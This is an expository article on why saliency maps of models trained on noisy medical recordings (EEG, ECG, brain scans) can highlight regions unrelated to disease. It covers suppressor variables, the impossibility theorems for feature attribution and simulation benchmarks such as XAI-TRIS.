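# False highlights in saliency maps of noisy medical signals, and the risk of diagnostic error

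## Saliency maps, noisy recordings and what counts as a false highlight

A saliency map, also called an attribution map or heatmap, shows a score for how important each part of a model's input is to its output. In medicine, the input is usually an image, such as an MRI scan or a radiograph, or an electrical recording, such as an electroencephalogram (EEG) of the brain, taken at the scalp, or an electrocardiogram (ECG) of the heart. The output is a score for a disease. Software lays the importance scores over the input as colours so that a doctor or an engineer can see what the output depended on.

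Such a map can mark a place where there is nothing to find. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, trained a neural network on 841 brain images without a tumour and 889 with one, and then drew maps for images that the network had not seen. On one image without a tumour the map still marked a region. An ordinary significance test gave that region a p-value of 0.00 after rounding, and a test that allows for how the map picked the region gave 0.43. (The images come from a study of gliomas, so "without a tumour" describes the image and perhaps not the patient.)

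Here, a highlighted region is the set of input parts whose scores exceed a chosen threshold. A false highlight is a highlighted region with no statistical relation to the condition being diagnosed. Because this definition refers to the condition rather than the model, a map can describe its model correctly and still contain a false highlight.

### How the maps are computed

The simplest saliency map uses a derivative. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a linear model, where the score is $w^\top x + b$ and the size of the weight $w_i$ gives the importance of pixel $i$. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, with the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel as that pixel's weight. The map shows the absolute value of each derivative. A high value means that a small change in the pixel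 would change the score a lot, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model based its answer on that pixel.

The two claims can come apart even with a single input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, took the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no importance, although the input is the whole reason why the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image) to the actual input $x$:

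$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores now sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, and in the example the input gets its full credit of 1. But any part of the input that equals the baseline scores zero, because the factor in front of the integral is zero. With an all-zero baseline, a stretch of ECG that is flat at zero gets no colour, even where the missing wave is the finding.

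Class activation mapping (CAM) uses the last convolutional layer of a network, which holds a stack of coarse grids that each record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used networks that sum each grid $f_k$ over all positions and then combine the sums with weights $w_k^c$ for the class $c$. Swapping the order of the two summations gives the map, which has a value $M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$ at every position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to networks of other designs by replacing the weights with the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid, averaged over positions, and setting negative totals to zero. Both methods produce a small map, 14 by 14 cells in a common network, and software enlarges it to fit the image, which creates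 the smooth outline that a reader sees. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block 16 pixels across, so a small lesion may fill only a fraction of one cell.

Perturbation methods need no access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and recorded how the output changed. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses each patch's coefficient as its score. Because the subsets are random, two runs on the same scan can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method was fairly robust to this, but *Why Should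 You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the procedure has sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for sharing credit among players. In the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out, one reveals the parts of the input one at a time and credits each part with the change in the model's expected output when it appears. The order of revealing affects the credit, so the score is the average over all orders. With $F$ for the set of all $M$ parts and $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the parts in $S$ are known, this comes to

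$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The expectation is hard to compute, and common approximations fill in the unknown parts as if they were independent of the known ones. But values from neighbouring pixels, ECG leads and EEG electrodes are strongly dependent on each other.

Well-regarded methods can also disagree about the same model. If the output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,3)$, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley averaging attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked out this case, wrote that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

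Turning a map into a highlighted region takes a threshold, and common choices all but guarantee a region. Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the map's own maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues everything above 15%. Both groups were locating objects in photographs that certainly contained one. On a scan, whether there is anything to locate is the question, and a threshold tied to the map's own maximum leaves a region on any scan where the map has a positive value at all, however faint. (A fixed threshold does permit an empty result. Miwa and colleagues used one, and on their tumour-free image a region cleared it anyway.)

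### Noise in the recordings

EEG electrodes pick up voltages from a few to perhaps a hundred millionths of a volt, and the brain is only one source of them. The eyeball carries a standing electrical charge, so blinks and eye movements produce large, slow deflections, strongest at the forehead. Muscles of the jaw, scalp and neck add fast, irregular activity. Filters remove only some of this. Eilts, Ivucic and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Insights Into EEG Classification and Its Alignment to Neural Correlates*, removed the 50 Hz power-line hum and kept the band from 1 to 60 Hz, which contains brain rhythms but also eye and muscle signals.

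Volume conduction causes a different problem, because a strong signal at an electrode may not come from the tissue beneath it. Brain tissue, skull and scalp all conduct electricity, so the current from one source reaches many electrodes and every electrode records a weighted mixture of sources. A disturbance at one electrode also usually shows up at its neighbours, and a model can use their signals to subtract it.

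In an ECG, breathing and body movement make the trace drift slowly up and down (baseline wander). This drift can raise or lower the ST segment, the stretch after the main spike that cardiologists check for signs of a heart attack. A filter strong enough to remove the drift can also distort this segment. Electrode motion is a worse problem because stretching of the skin under an electrode can produce a bump about as wide and tall as a real wave, and no frequency filter separates the two reliably. Mains hum is a regular ripple at 50 or 60 Hz that is easy to recognise and fairly easy to filter.

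Medical images contain noise from the acquisition itself. A low-dose X-ray image is formed from a limited number of photons, and an MRI scanner picks up thermal noise from the body and its own electronics. Images also contain things people added, such as the letter that marks the patient's left or right side on a radiograph, or ink and rulers in photographs of skin. Hospitals also differ in their scanners, settings, image compression and patients, so the texture typical of one hospital's images can be correlated with a high rate of disease.

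The most important property of noise for a saliency map is whether it correlates with the diagnosis in the training data. Thermal grain usually doesn't, so a network can gain accuracy only by ignoring or cancelling it. A hospital's marker may well correlate with the diagnosis, in which case the network can gain accuracy by using the marker as a clue.

### Three failures that look alike

Sometimes the map marks something that the model did not use. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, built a check for this. They trained networks to output the height of a single wave of the heartbeat in each of the 12 leads, so that the map for a T-wave height, for instance, ought to concentrate on the T wave in that lead. Most of the methods they compared did not concentrate on the right moment of the beat. Grad-CAM, the method that ECG researchers use most,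 was among those that failed, and the plain gradient map was the exception. (Neighbouring waves might matter as context, as Wagner and colleagues grant, so a spread-out map is suspicious and not proof.)

In other cases the map is faithful, meaning that it marks what the model used, but the model used an artifact. Eilts and colleagues give an example from a study of attention rather than disease. Sixteen people heard two stories at once, and networks used the EEG to identify which side each person was listening to, with an average accuracy of 71%. The researchers split the signal into components, labelled each as brain, eye, muscle or other noise, and added up the map's scores for each component. An eye component was among the most relevant in every group of network filters they examined. The experiment did not control where the listeners looked, and they may well have turned their eyes towards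 the voice they were following.

Whether an artifact of this sort counts as a false highlight depends on where the data come from. In the training data, the artifact is associated with the label, so the highlight isn't false by the strict definition. It becomes false at another hospital or laboratory where that association no longer holds. The model's accuracy falls there too, which at least gives someone a chance to discover the problem.

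In the last case, the map is faithful and the model is accurate, but the highlighted part of the input carries no information about the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while baseline blood pressure shifts with age. A good model corrects for that baseline, so age affects its output and gets a high score, although age alone does not help predict who is ill. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. In an EEG, an electrode near the eye could be a suppressor variable if a network uses it to subtract blinks from the signals of the electrodes behind it. Deleting that electrode would make the model worse, so the highlight would pass a test of faithfulness.

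This casts some doubt on the conclusion Eilts and colleagues drew from the high relevance of the eye components, that eye movements improve the classification. A network that only used the eye signal to clean the other channels could produce high relevance too, and because they summed absolute values, the totals don't show in which direction the eye signal pushed the output. The attention experiment doesn't rule out either explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues faced a related problem in 2017 and turned to axioms because none of the empirical evaluations they could think of distinguished a faulty model from a faulty map.

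Artifacts are the easiest false highlights for a clinician to notice by eye, provided they have a familiar shape and place. A radiologist will see that the colour sits on the letter in the corner, and an EEG reader will recognise a blink. Scanner texture spread over the whole image is harder to spot. When a map marks something the model did not use, the clinician may notice that the mark is odd but can't tell whether the model or the map is at fault. If the mark falls on plausible tissue, the clinician won't notice a problem at all. Cancelled noise is probably the hardest to recognise. The clinician sees an ordinary stretch of signal under the colour, but that is weak grounds for dismissing the highlight, since networks do find things in recordings that experts cannot. Wagner and colleagues list several from the ECG literature, including anaemia, and atrial fibrillation in a patient whose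 rhythm is normal at the time of recording.

### From a false highlight to a diagnostic error

A false highlight harms a patient only if a reader believes something because of it, the belief changes a decision, and the decision leaves the patient worse off. With the tumour-free brain image, a radiologist would have to mistake the coloured patch for suspicious tissue and order a biopsy that she would not otherwise have ordered, and the biopsy would have to injure the patient. The patch could also cause the opposite error if it held her attention and she missed a real lesion elsewhere.

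False highlights can also lead to error less directly, by changing how much people trust a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues imagined a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu and can then decide whether to trust the prediction. This works only if the doctor can recognise a bad reason. Haufe and colleagues remark that a radiologist would likely trust a cancer diagnosis if told that it rested on a patch she considers cancerous. If the map highlighted that patch wrongly, she would be trusting the prediction for a false reason, and the prediction may be wrong too. Haufe and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which people reject a sound model because they see high scores on parts unrelated to the disease.

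Each link can break, which makes the size of the final risk hard to guess from the first link alone. Suppose that half of all maps contained a false highlight, that readers believed one in ten of these, and that one belief in ten changed a decision. One case in 200 would then end in a changed decision, and some of those changes would do no harm. (The numbers are invented. What matters is that a 50% failure rate for maps and a 0.5% rate of altered decisions are compatible.)

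Different kinds of evidence therefore apply to different links. Theory shows that a false highlight can arise even with the best possible model, but not how often this happens in real recordings. Simulations measure how often it happens in data where the experimenter has built in the correct answer. Audits of trained models use real recordings, where the correct answer is usually only partly known. Statistical tests for highlighted regions also act at this first link, by reducing the number of false highlights that reach a reader.

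Measuring how a map affects clinicians' beliefs and decisions requires reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose cases with and without the map and researchers compare their answers with a reference diagnosis. Wagner and colleagues likewise say that only studies with cardiologists can settle whether a map is useful to them as side information. Evidence of harm to patients would have to come from records of clinical use, and those depend on somebody having noticed that the map, rather than the model or the doctor, caused the diagnostic error.

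## Theory: why a map can mark parts that carry no information about the disease

A saliency map can highlight an input that only helps the model cancel noise, even when the model is the best possible. This follows from a few lines of algebra.

### Two electrodes and a blink

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two recording channels. One contains the signal of interest $s$ and a strong disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, so that $x_1 = s + d$. The other contains only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. Since $x_1 - x_2 = s$, the best linear model has the weights $(1, -1)$ and recovers the signal exactly. A gradient map of a linear model shows the size of the weights, so it gives both channels the same colour, even though $x_2$ alone carries no information about $s$.

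Real recordings never contain such a clean copy of the noise. Take two EEG electrodes. The first sits at the temple, over a damaged part of the brain, and picks up slow waves from the damage ($s$) together with blinks ($d$). The other sits beside the eye and picks up the blinks plus some sensor noise of its own ($e$). Let the three sources be independent, with variances of 1 for $s$, 4 for $d$ and 1 for $e$. Each electrode then has a variance of 5, the covariance between them is 4, and only the temple electrode has any covariance with $s$. The least-squares weights are

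$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, s) = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5/9 \\ -4/9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eye electrode gets 80% of the temple electrode's score, which is above any of the usual thresholds. Including it also improves the model. The temple electrode alone accounts for 20% of the variance of $s$ and the eye electrode alone accounts for none, but together they account for 56%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the fitted weights just converge on these values.

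The 80% is the covariance between the electrodes divided by the variance of the eye electrode, 4/5. It depends on how cleanly the eye electrode records the blinks, not on the strength of the brain signal. Without the sensor noise, the eye electrode's score would equal the temple electrode's. If the eye electrode recorded the blinks cleanly but at half their size, the weights would be $(1, -2)$, and the map would highlight that electrode most, even though it carries no information about the disease.

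A suppressor can't be reliably recognised by a negative weight either. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes differ only in the first of two channels, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, with the same sign. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum. Haufe and colleagues consider the extreme case of a surgeon who uses such weights to decide which brain tissue to cut, and who could cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

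In practice, an electrode beside the eye would also pick up a little of the brain signal, because the head conducts electricity. Suppose it receives a tenth of $s$. The weights change only slightly, to about $(0.56, -0.44)$, so a map would give the eye electrode 78% of the temple electrode's score even though it receives only 10% of the signal amplitude. This is no longer strictly a false highlight, but it would mislead a reader almost as badly.

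### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues proposed to turn the question round. The weights describe how to get from the recording to the output. An activation pattern describes how strongly the output is reflected in each channel, and one computes it as the covariance of each input with the output, which for a linear model is the covariance matrix times the weights:

$$a = \Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 5/9 \\ -4/9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 25/9 - 16/9 \\ 20/9 - 20/9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

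After this conversion, the eye electrode's value is zero. The full formula also divides by the variance of the output, which changes the scale but leaves the zero unchanged. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a study of magnetic brain recordings, applies the same conversion because a source can receive a raw weight even if it only helps to cancel correlated noise.

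The eye electrode's exact zero in the activation pattern depends on the model having the best weights. Many training procedures penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. With a moderate penalty, the weights in the electrode example become $(0.3, -0.2)$ and the activation pattern becomes $(0.7, 0.2)$, because the output now contains some uncancelled blink, which correlates with the eye electrode. An activation pattern describes the model as a whole, so it doesn't show what happened in one patient's recording. It also doesn't remove an artifact that accompanies the disease in the training data, such as a hospital's marker on a radiograph, because the marker covaries with the output.

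### What the proofs cover

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what popular explainable AI (XAI) methods do in a setting of this kind. One input equals the class, +1 or −1, plus noise. The other input, the suppressor, is only noise. The two noises have correlation $c$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. In the best classifier, the suppressor's weight is $-c\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ times the weight of the informative input, so it is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated.

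The gradient is the weight, so a gradient map marks the suppressor. LIME fits a linear model to one that is already linear, so it recovers roughly the same weights. Integrated gradients multiplies the weight by the distance of the input from its baseline, $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, which is non-zero except where the two coincide. (The formula printed in the paper has squares, which don't follow from the paper's own definition, but the conclusion holds.) SHAP also gives the suppressor a non-zero score, as do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through a network one layer at a time, reduces to the weights in a linear model (Haufe and colleagues, 2026).

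The electrode example shows how large these scores can get. When $s = 1$, $d = -2$ and $e = 0$, the temple electrode reads −1, the eye electrode reads −2, and the model's output is 1/3. If all sources are normally distributed, the scores are as follows.

| Score | Temple electrode | Eye electrode |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| Integrated gradients with a zero baseline; SHAP with unknown inputs filled in as if independent | −0.56 | 0.89 |
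| SHAP with unknown inputs filled in according to their real dependence | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Rise in the model's mean squared error when the electrode is set to zero (average over all recordings) | 1.54 | 0.99 |
| Activation pattern (whole model) | 1 | 0 |

A map of integrated gradients that showed only positive contributions would colour the eye electrode and leave the temple electrode blank. The version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between inputs still gives the eye electrode about four times the score of the temple electrode at this moment, so SHAP's shortcut of treating inputs as independent does not fully explain the eye electrode's higher score.

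Researchers often judge a map with a masking test, which checks that removing the highest-scored parts of an input harms the model more than removing the lowest-scored parts. A map that highlights the eye electrode passes this test, because removing that electrode raises the mean squared error from 0.44 to 1.43 (see the row on error), while removing an electrode that the model ignored would not change the error. Wilming and colleagues proved the same for their setting, both for deleting an input and for shuffling its values between cases.

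Some methods did give the suppressor exactly zero, including the activation pattern, M-plots, FIRM, and one Shapley variant that divides up the variance explained by the fitted model. M-plots show the model's average output at each value of an input, with the other inputs at whatever values usually accompany it. FIRM measures how much this average varies. All the methods that gave zero use the correlations in the training data, while most of those that failed start from the model and a single test case. Using the correlations isn't enough by itself, though, because the SHAP version in the third row uses them and still fails.

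These results apply to a linear model with two inputs, one of which is a suppressor that carries no information about the disease. They do not cover Grad-CAM, which needs a convolutional layer that this model lacks.

### A non-linear case

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example in which the class depends on a combination of two signals and on neither of them alone. (Programmers know this type of rule as XOR, for "exclusive or".) Three inputs record

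$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

and the class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. In EEG terms, one could imagine a disease that shows only in whether two brain regions swing in the same direction or in opposite ones. The disturbance reaches their electrodes with opposite signs, as a sideways glance does at the two temples, and a third electrode records the disturbance alone.

The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. The derivatives of this product with respect to the three inputs are

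$$s_2, \qquad s_1, \qquad s_1 - s_2$$

The third is zero only when the two signals are equal. When they have opposite signs, its absolute value is $|s_1| + |s_2|$, which is larger than either of the others. So if the patients are the people whose two signals have opposite signs, the electrode with no brain signal is the hottest spot on every patient's gradient map and never on a healthy person's.

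Gjølbye and colleagues drew 2,500 samples from this process and found that LIME and a common way of computing SHAP values also gave the third input substantial scores. The ordinary activation pattern avoids that mistake, but it also misses the two electrodes that matter. It relies on covariance, which only detects straight-line relations, and all three inputs have zero covariance with $s_1 s_2$, so the pattern is blank everywhere. Gjølbye and colleagues designed PatternLocal to address this by computing an activation pattern from cases similar to the one at hand.

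### Chance patterns and rescaled colours

A small training set can produce false highlights without any suppressor. Suppose someone trains a model on scans of 20 patients and 20 healthy people, with 10,000 pixels each, and that no pixel is related to the disease. The difference between the group averages at each pixel has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.32$, in units of the pixel's own standard deviation. If the 10,000 differences are independent, the largest will typically be about four times that standard deviation, or nearly 1.3. That would be a large effect if it were real, and a model fitted to these scans will put weight on it. With 2,000 people in each group, the largest chance difference shrinks to about 0.13.

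Neighbouring pixels in a real scan are not independent, so there are fewer chances for a fluke, but each fluke spreads over a smooth patch, which looks more like a lesion than a single pixel does. A model that relied only on flukes would fail on new patients, and somebody would notice. But if the model has also learned a real sign of the disease, it can do well on new patients while still relying on some flukes.

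With so few scans, the data also don't determine the weights. A linear model with 10,000 weights and 40 training scans has at least 9,960 independent directions in which the weights can change without altering its output on any of those scans, and each choice of weights gives a different map. Deep networks trained on the same data can also give different maps, in their case because training can end at different weights depending on the starting weights. *Signal or noise?*, an audit of ECG networks, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the maps of networks that had the same data and task but different random seeds.

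Then there is the display. Software commonly divides each map by its own largest score, so that colours always run up to full intensity:

$$\tilde{m}_i = \frac{|m_i|}{\max_j |m_j|}$$

As long as any score differs from zero, some part of the map gets a value of 1. Multiplying all scores by a thousand, or dividing them by a thousand, leaves the picture unchanged. If one draws 1,000 scores at random from a normal distribution, the largest will usually be around 3.4 standard deviations. After rescaling, roughly 90 of the 1,000 parts lie above half of full intensity, and a threshold at 20% of the maximum keeps about half of the map. None of this requires a model that has learned anything. (Anyone who then runs an ordinary significance test on the hottest region adds a bias, because the high score is the reason for testing it.)

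Rescaling also hides how weak a model is. If the variance of the brain signal in the electrode example falls from 1 to 0.01, the best model accounts for about 1% of the variance of $s$ instead of 56%, and its weights shrink to roughly $(0.012, -0.010)$. The rescaled map still shows 1 at the temple and 0.8 beside the eye. A colour scale fixed in advance for all patients would make the weak model's map look faint, but it would not remove the suppressor from the map.

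### The impossibility theorems

The suppressor argument assumes that a score correctly describes how the model reacts to an input. For integrated gradients and SHAP, even this is doubtful when the model is complicated. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines whether the scores alone are enough to work out what the model does near a given case. For example, a user might want to know whether the output rises when a certain input rises, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output at all.

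Their main theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on that input's own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bends elsewhere, as reasonably large neural networks are. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of the case.

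Under these conditions, any rule for deciding between two kinds of local behaviour from the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where both quantities refer to the worst case over the models in question. A rule that ignores the map and tosses a coin achieves equality.

Consider three models with a single input, whose value is 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient. The first model's output rises from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and then stays flat. The second model's output stays at 0 until halfway and then rises to 1. The third model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 by halfway and then falls to 1. Near the patient's value, the first model is flat, the second is rising and the third is falling. By completeness, the input still gets a score of 1 in all three, because each output goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's value. Conversely, two models can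 behave identically around the patient's value and get different scores because their outputs differ at the baseline. The same argument holds with many inputs, where linearity ensures that the bends count toward the score of the input in question.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random and a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at the case of interest in between a quarter and a half of models. They then trained networks on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. To find the true answer, they varied one input by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets,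 but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

None of the eight datasets contained medical images or physiological recordings. The image experiments tested single pixels, while a clinician looks at regions, though the theorem does extend to groups of inputs. The result rules out a guarantee that holds for all models of a flexible class, but SHAP may be more reliable for a particular trained network than for the class as a whole, so I would not read the result as proof that every SHAP map of a scan is random.

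The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their scores reveal their weights. The gradient is reliable if the question concerns a small enough change to the input. The theorem also doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which is not complete because it discards negative totals, but this doesn't show that Grad-CAM is reliable.

One can also test the model directly, without a map, by changing the input many times and recording the output. For ten watermark pixels and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time without false alarms. This test can show whether the watermark affects the output, but not whether the watermark is related to the disease.

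### What "important" should mean

One can object that a map which marks a suppressor is not wrong, because the model does use it. If the eye electrode comes loose and reads zero, the model's mean squared error is 1.43, which is worse than the 1.00 from guessing the average every time. An engineer who maintains the system needs to know this, and a map that left the eye electrode blank would hide it. Sundararajan and colleagues made a version of this requirement an axiom for integrated gradients: if two inputs differ in only one part and the outputs differ, that part must get a non-zero score. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* similarly requires that whatever appears in an explanation have a justification in the model.

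The reply is that this explains the model, but the clinician is asking about the patient. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, point out that people will typically take a brain region highlighted for a neurological disease to be a correlate of the disease, or even a cause. They propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the diagnosis. In their example, which works like the one with age and blood pressure, the baseline of a physiological marker differs between the sexes, and a clinician who sees "sex" highlighted may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

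The word "use" is also less clear than the objection implies. Haufe and colleagues describe a model that cancels a nuisance so completely that its output is independent of the nuisance, and they doubt whether such a model can be said to base its decision on it. In the electrode example without sensor noise, a stronger blink raises both readings by the same amount, so the output doesn't change. Unplugging the eye electrode does change the output. Most saliency methods change one input while holding the others fixed, or do something equivalent, which is more like unplugging an electrode than like anything that happens in a patient's head.

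But the proposed criterion fails if one applies it to each input separately. In the XOR example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each independent of the class, so the criterion would reject the two electrodes that carry the signal along with the one that doesn't. One has to apply it to groups of inputs, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ together are related to the class, while $x_3$ isn't, either alone or paired with just one of them.

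A suppressor is still useful as evidence, because once the temple reading is known, the eye reading changes the best estimate of $s$. A human EEG reader makes the same comparison when she checks the channels near the eyes to decide whether a slow wave is a blink. But a single colour scale can't distinguish the site of an abnormality from a region used for comparison. For a linear model, one can display the weights next to the activation pattern, and a channel with a large weight and a pattern near zero probably cancels noise. Deep networks have no equally simple pair of pictures. A clinician who sees only the colour can't tell which role a region plays, so a map meant for her should have to meet the stricter standard, even if the engineer keeps the other one.

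## Simulations in which the right answer is known

The algebra of suppressor variables shows that false highlights can arise, but not how much of the colour on a typical map is false. Measuring that requires knowing whether each pixel or channel has anything to do with the diagnosis, which nobody knows for a real scan. A radiologist can outline a tumour, but the tumour may also have changed the tissue outside the outline, and a network may have picked up that change. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) adds that nobody knows in advance which features or shortcuts a network has learned from real images. In a simulation, the experimenter generates a random background, adds a class-dependent signal in places she chooses, and records those places. All colour outside them is false, so a computer can add it up.

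The known answer can also be what the model relies on, rather than something about the data. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) controlled what their models relied on (in one example, two boxes that identify a letter) and checked the saliency maps against it. This tests whether a map is faithful to the model, not whether it contains false highlights.

The background noise also matters, because a simulation contains no suppressors if the noise at each time point is independent of the noise everywhere else, so it can't reveal the failures they cause. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) embeds its patterns in independent Gaussian noise. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for building such tests, also offers random walks and red noise, in which neighbouring time points share much of their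 noise.

Wilming and colleagues ran an early test with suppressors in the paper that proposed statistical dependence as the criterion of importance. In their images of 8 by 8 pixels, the class signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, and a random disturbance was in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a linear classifier could use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left. The researchers scored each map by the probability that a relevant pixel outranks an irrelevant one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Without any signal, all methods scored about 0.5. At the strongest of five signal levels, the classifiers were almost perfect and activation patterns scored close to 1, but LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6. Permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values between cases and records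 the increase in errors, even gave the corner with only the disturbance much more importance than the corner with only the signal.

### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended this design to non-linear problems. They hid tetrominoes, the four-block shapes known from Tetris, in images of 64 by 64 pixels and trained networks to tell a T from an L. Each dataset had 40,000 images. In three of the four tasks an image is a weighted sum of the shape $a$ and the noise $\eta$, both scaled to the same overall size:

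$$x = \alpha\,a + (1-\alpha)\,\eta$$

In the linear task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. The multiplicative task uses the same shapes in the same places, but the shape changes the strength of the noise instead of adding to it. In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether both differ from the background in the same direction. No single pixel in the XOR task is related to the class, so Clark and colleagues count a pixel as important if it belongs to a shape. In the fourth task, called RIGID, a smaller T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.

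They used three backgrounds. The first is white noise, in which every pixel is independent. The second is white noise blurred with a filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, so a pixel just outside the shape contains almost the same noise as a pixel just inside it. A network can subtract the outside pixel from the inside one to remove most of the noise, which makes the outside pixel a suppressor. The third consists of photographs.

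The accuracies suggest that the networks did subtract. In the linear task with white noise, the models reached 88 to 90% at $\alpha = 0.03$. With blurred noise they reached nearly 100%, although the signal was weaker ($\alpha = 0.02$).

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen saliency methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, all with an accuracy of at least 80%, and scored maps only for images that the models had classified correctly. They used three scores:

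- Precision takes as many of the hottest pixels as the shape has and gives the fraction that lie on the shape.
- Importance mass accuracy (IMA) is the share of the map's total score that lies on the shape. In the linear and XOR tasks, the two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before some smoothing at the edges, so a map with evenly spread colour would score somewhat more than 0.125.
- The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average distance one would have to move the colour to turn the map into the correct one. A near miss costs less than a distant one.

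For comparison, they also scored four maps that don't involve the network: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of two standard edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters. A saliency method that can't score higher than these locates the signal no better than someone could without a model.

Many methods failed this comparison. With blurred noise, the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all of them in the RIGID and XOR tasks. In the RIGID task, it was the best for the fully connected network and close to the best for the convolutional one. In other settings, some methods did no better than the simple maps. LIME did badly everywhere, though it improved when the images were 8 by 8 pixels. No method was best throughout. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which carry activation patterns through a network layer by layer, did well when the shapes had fixed positions but much worse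 when the shapes moved.

Most methods, though, beat the simple maps on precision for most combinations of task and model. Precision counts only the hottest pixels, while the other two scores count all the colour, so the hottest pixels probably often lay on the shape, with a lot of fainter colour elsewhere. If so, a display with a high threshold would show a clinician fewer false highlights than one that colours the whole image.

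The success of the Laplace filter also owes something to the design. A shape with fairly crisp edges on a blurred background is about the easiest thing an edge detector could meet, and Clark and colleagues warn that the shapes in the RIGID task stand out more than real objects would. The scoring of that task is also a little harsh. To tell a T from an L one has to see which neighbouring squares are empty, but the record of correct pixels contains only the filled ones. (In the linear and multiplicative tasks, Clark and colleagues did count the place where the absent shape would have been.)

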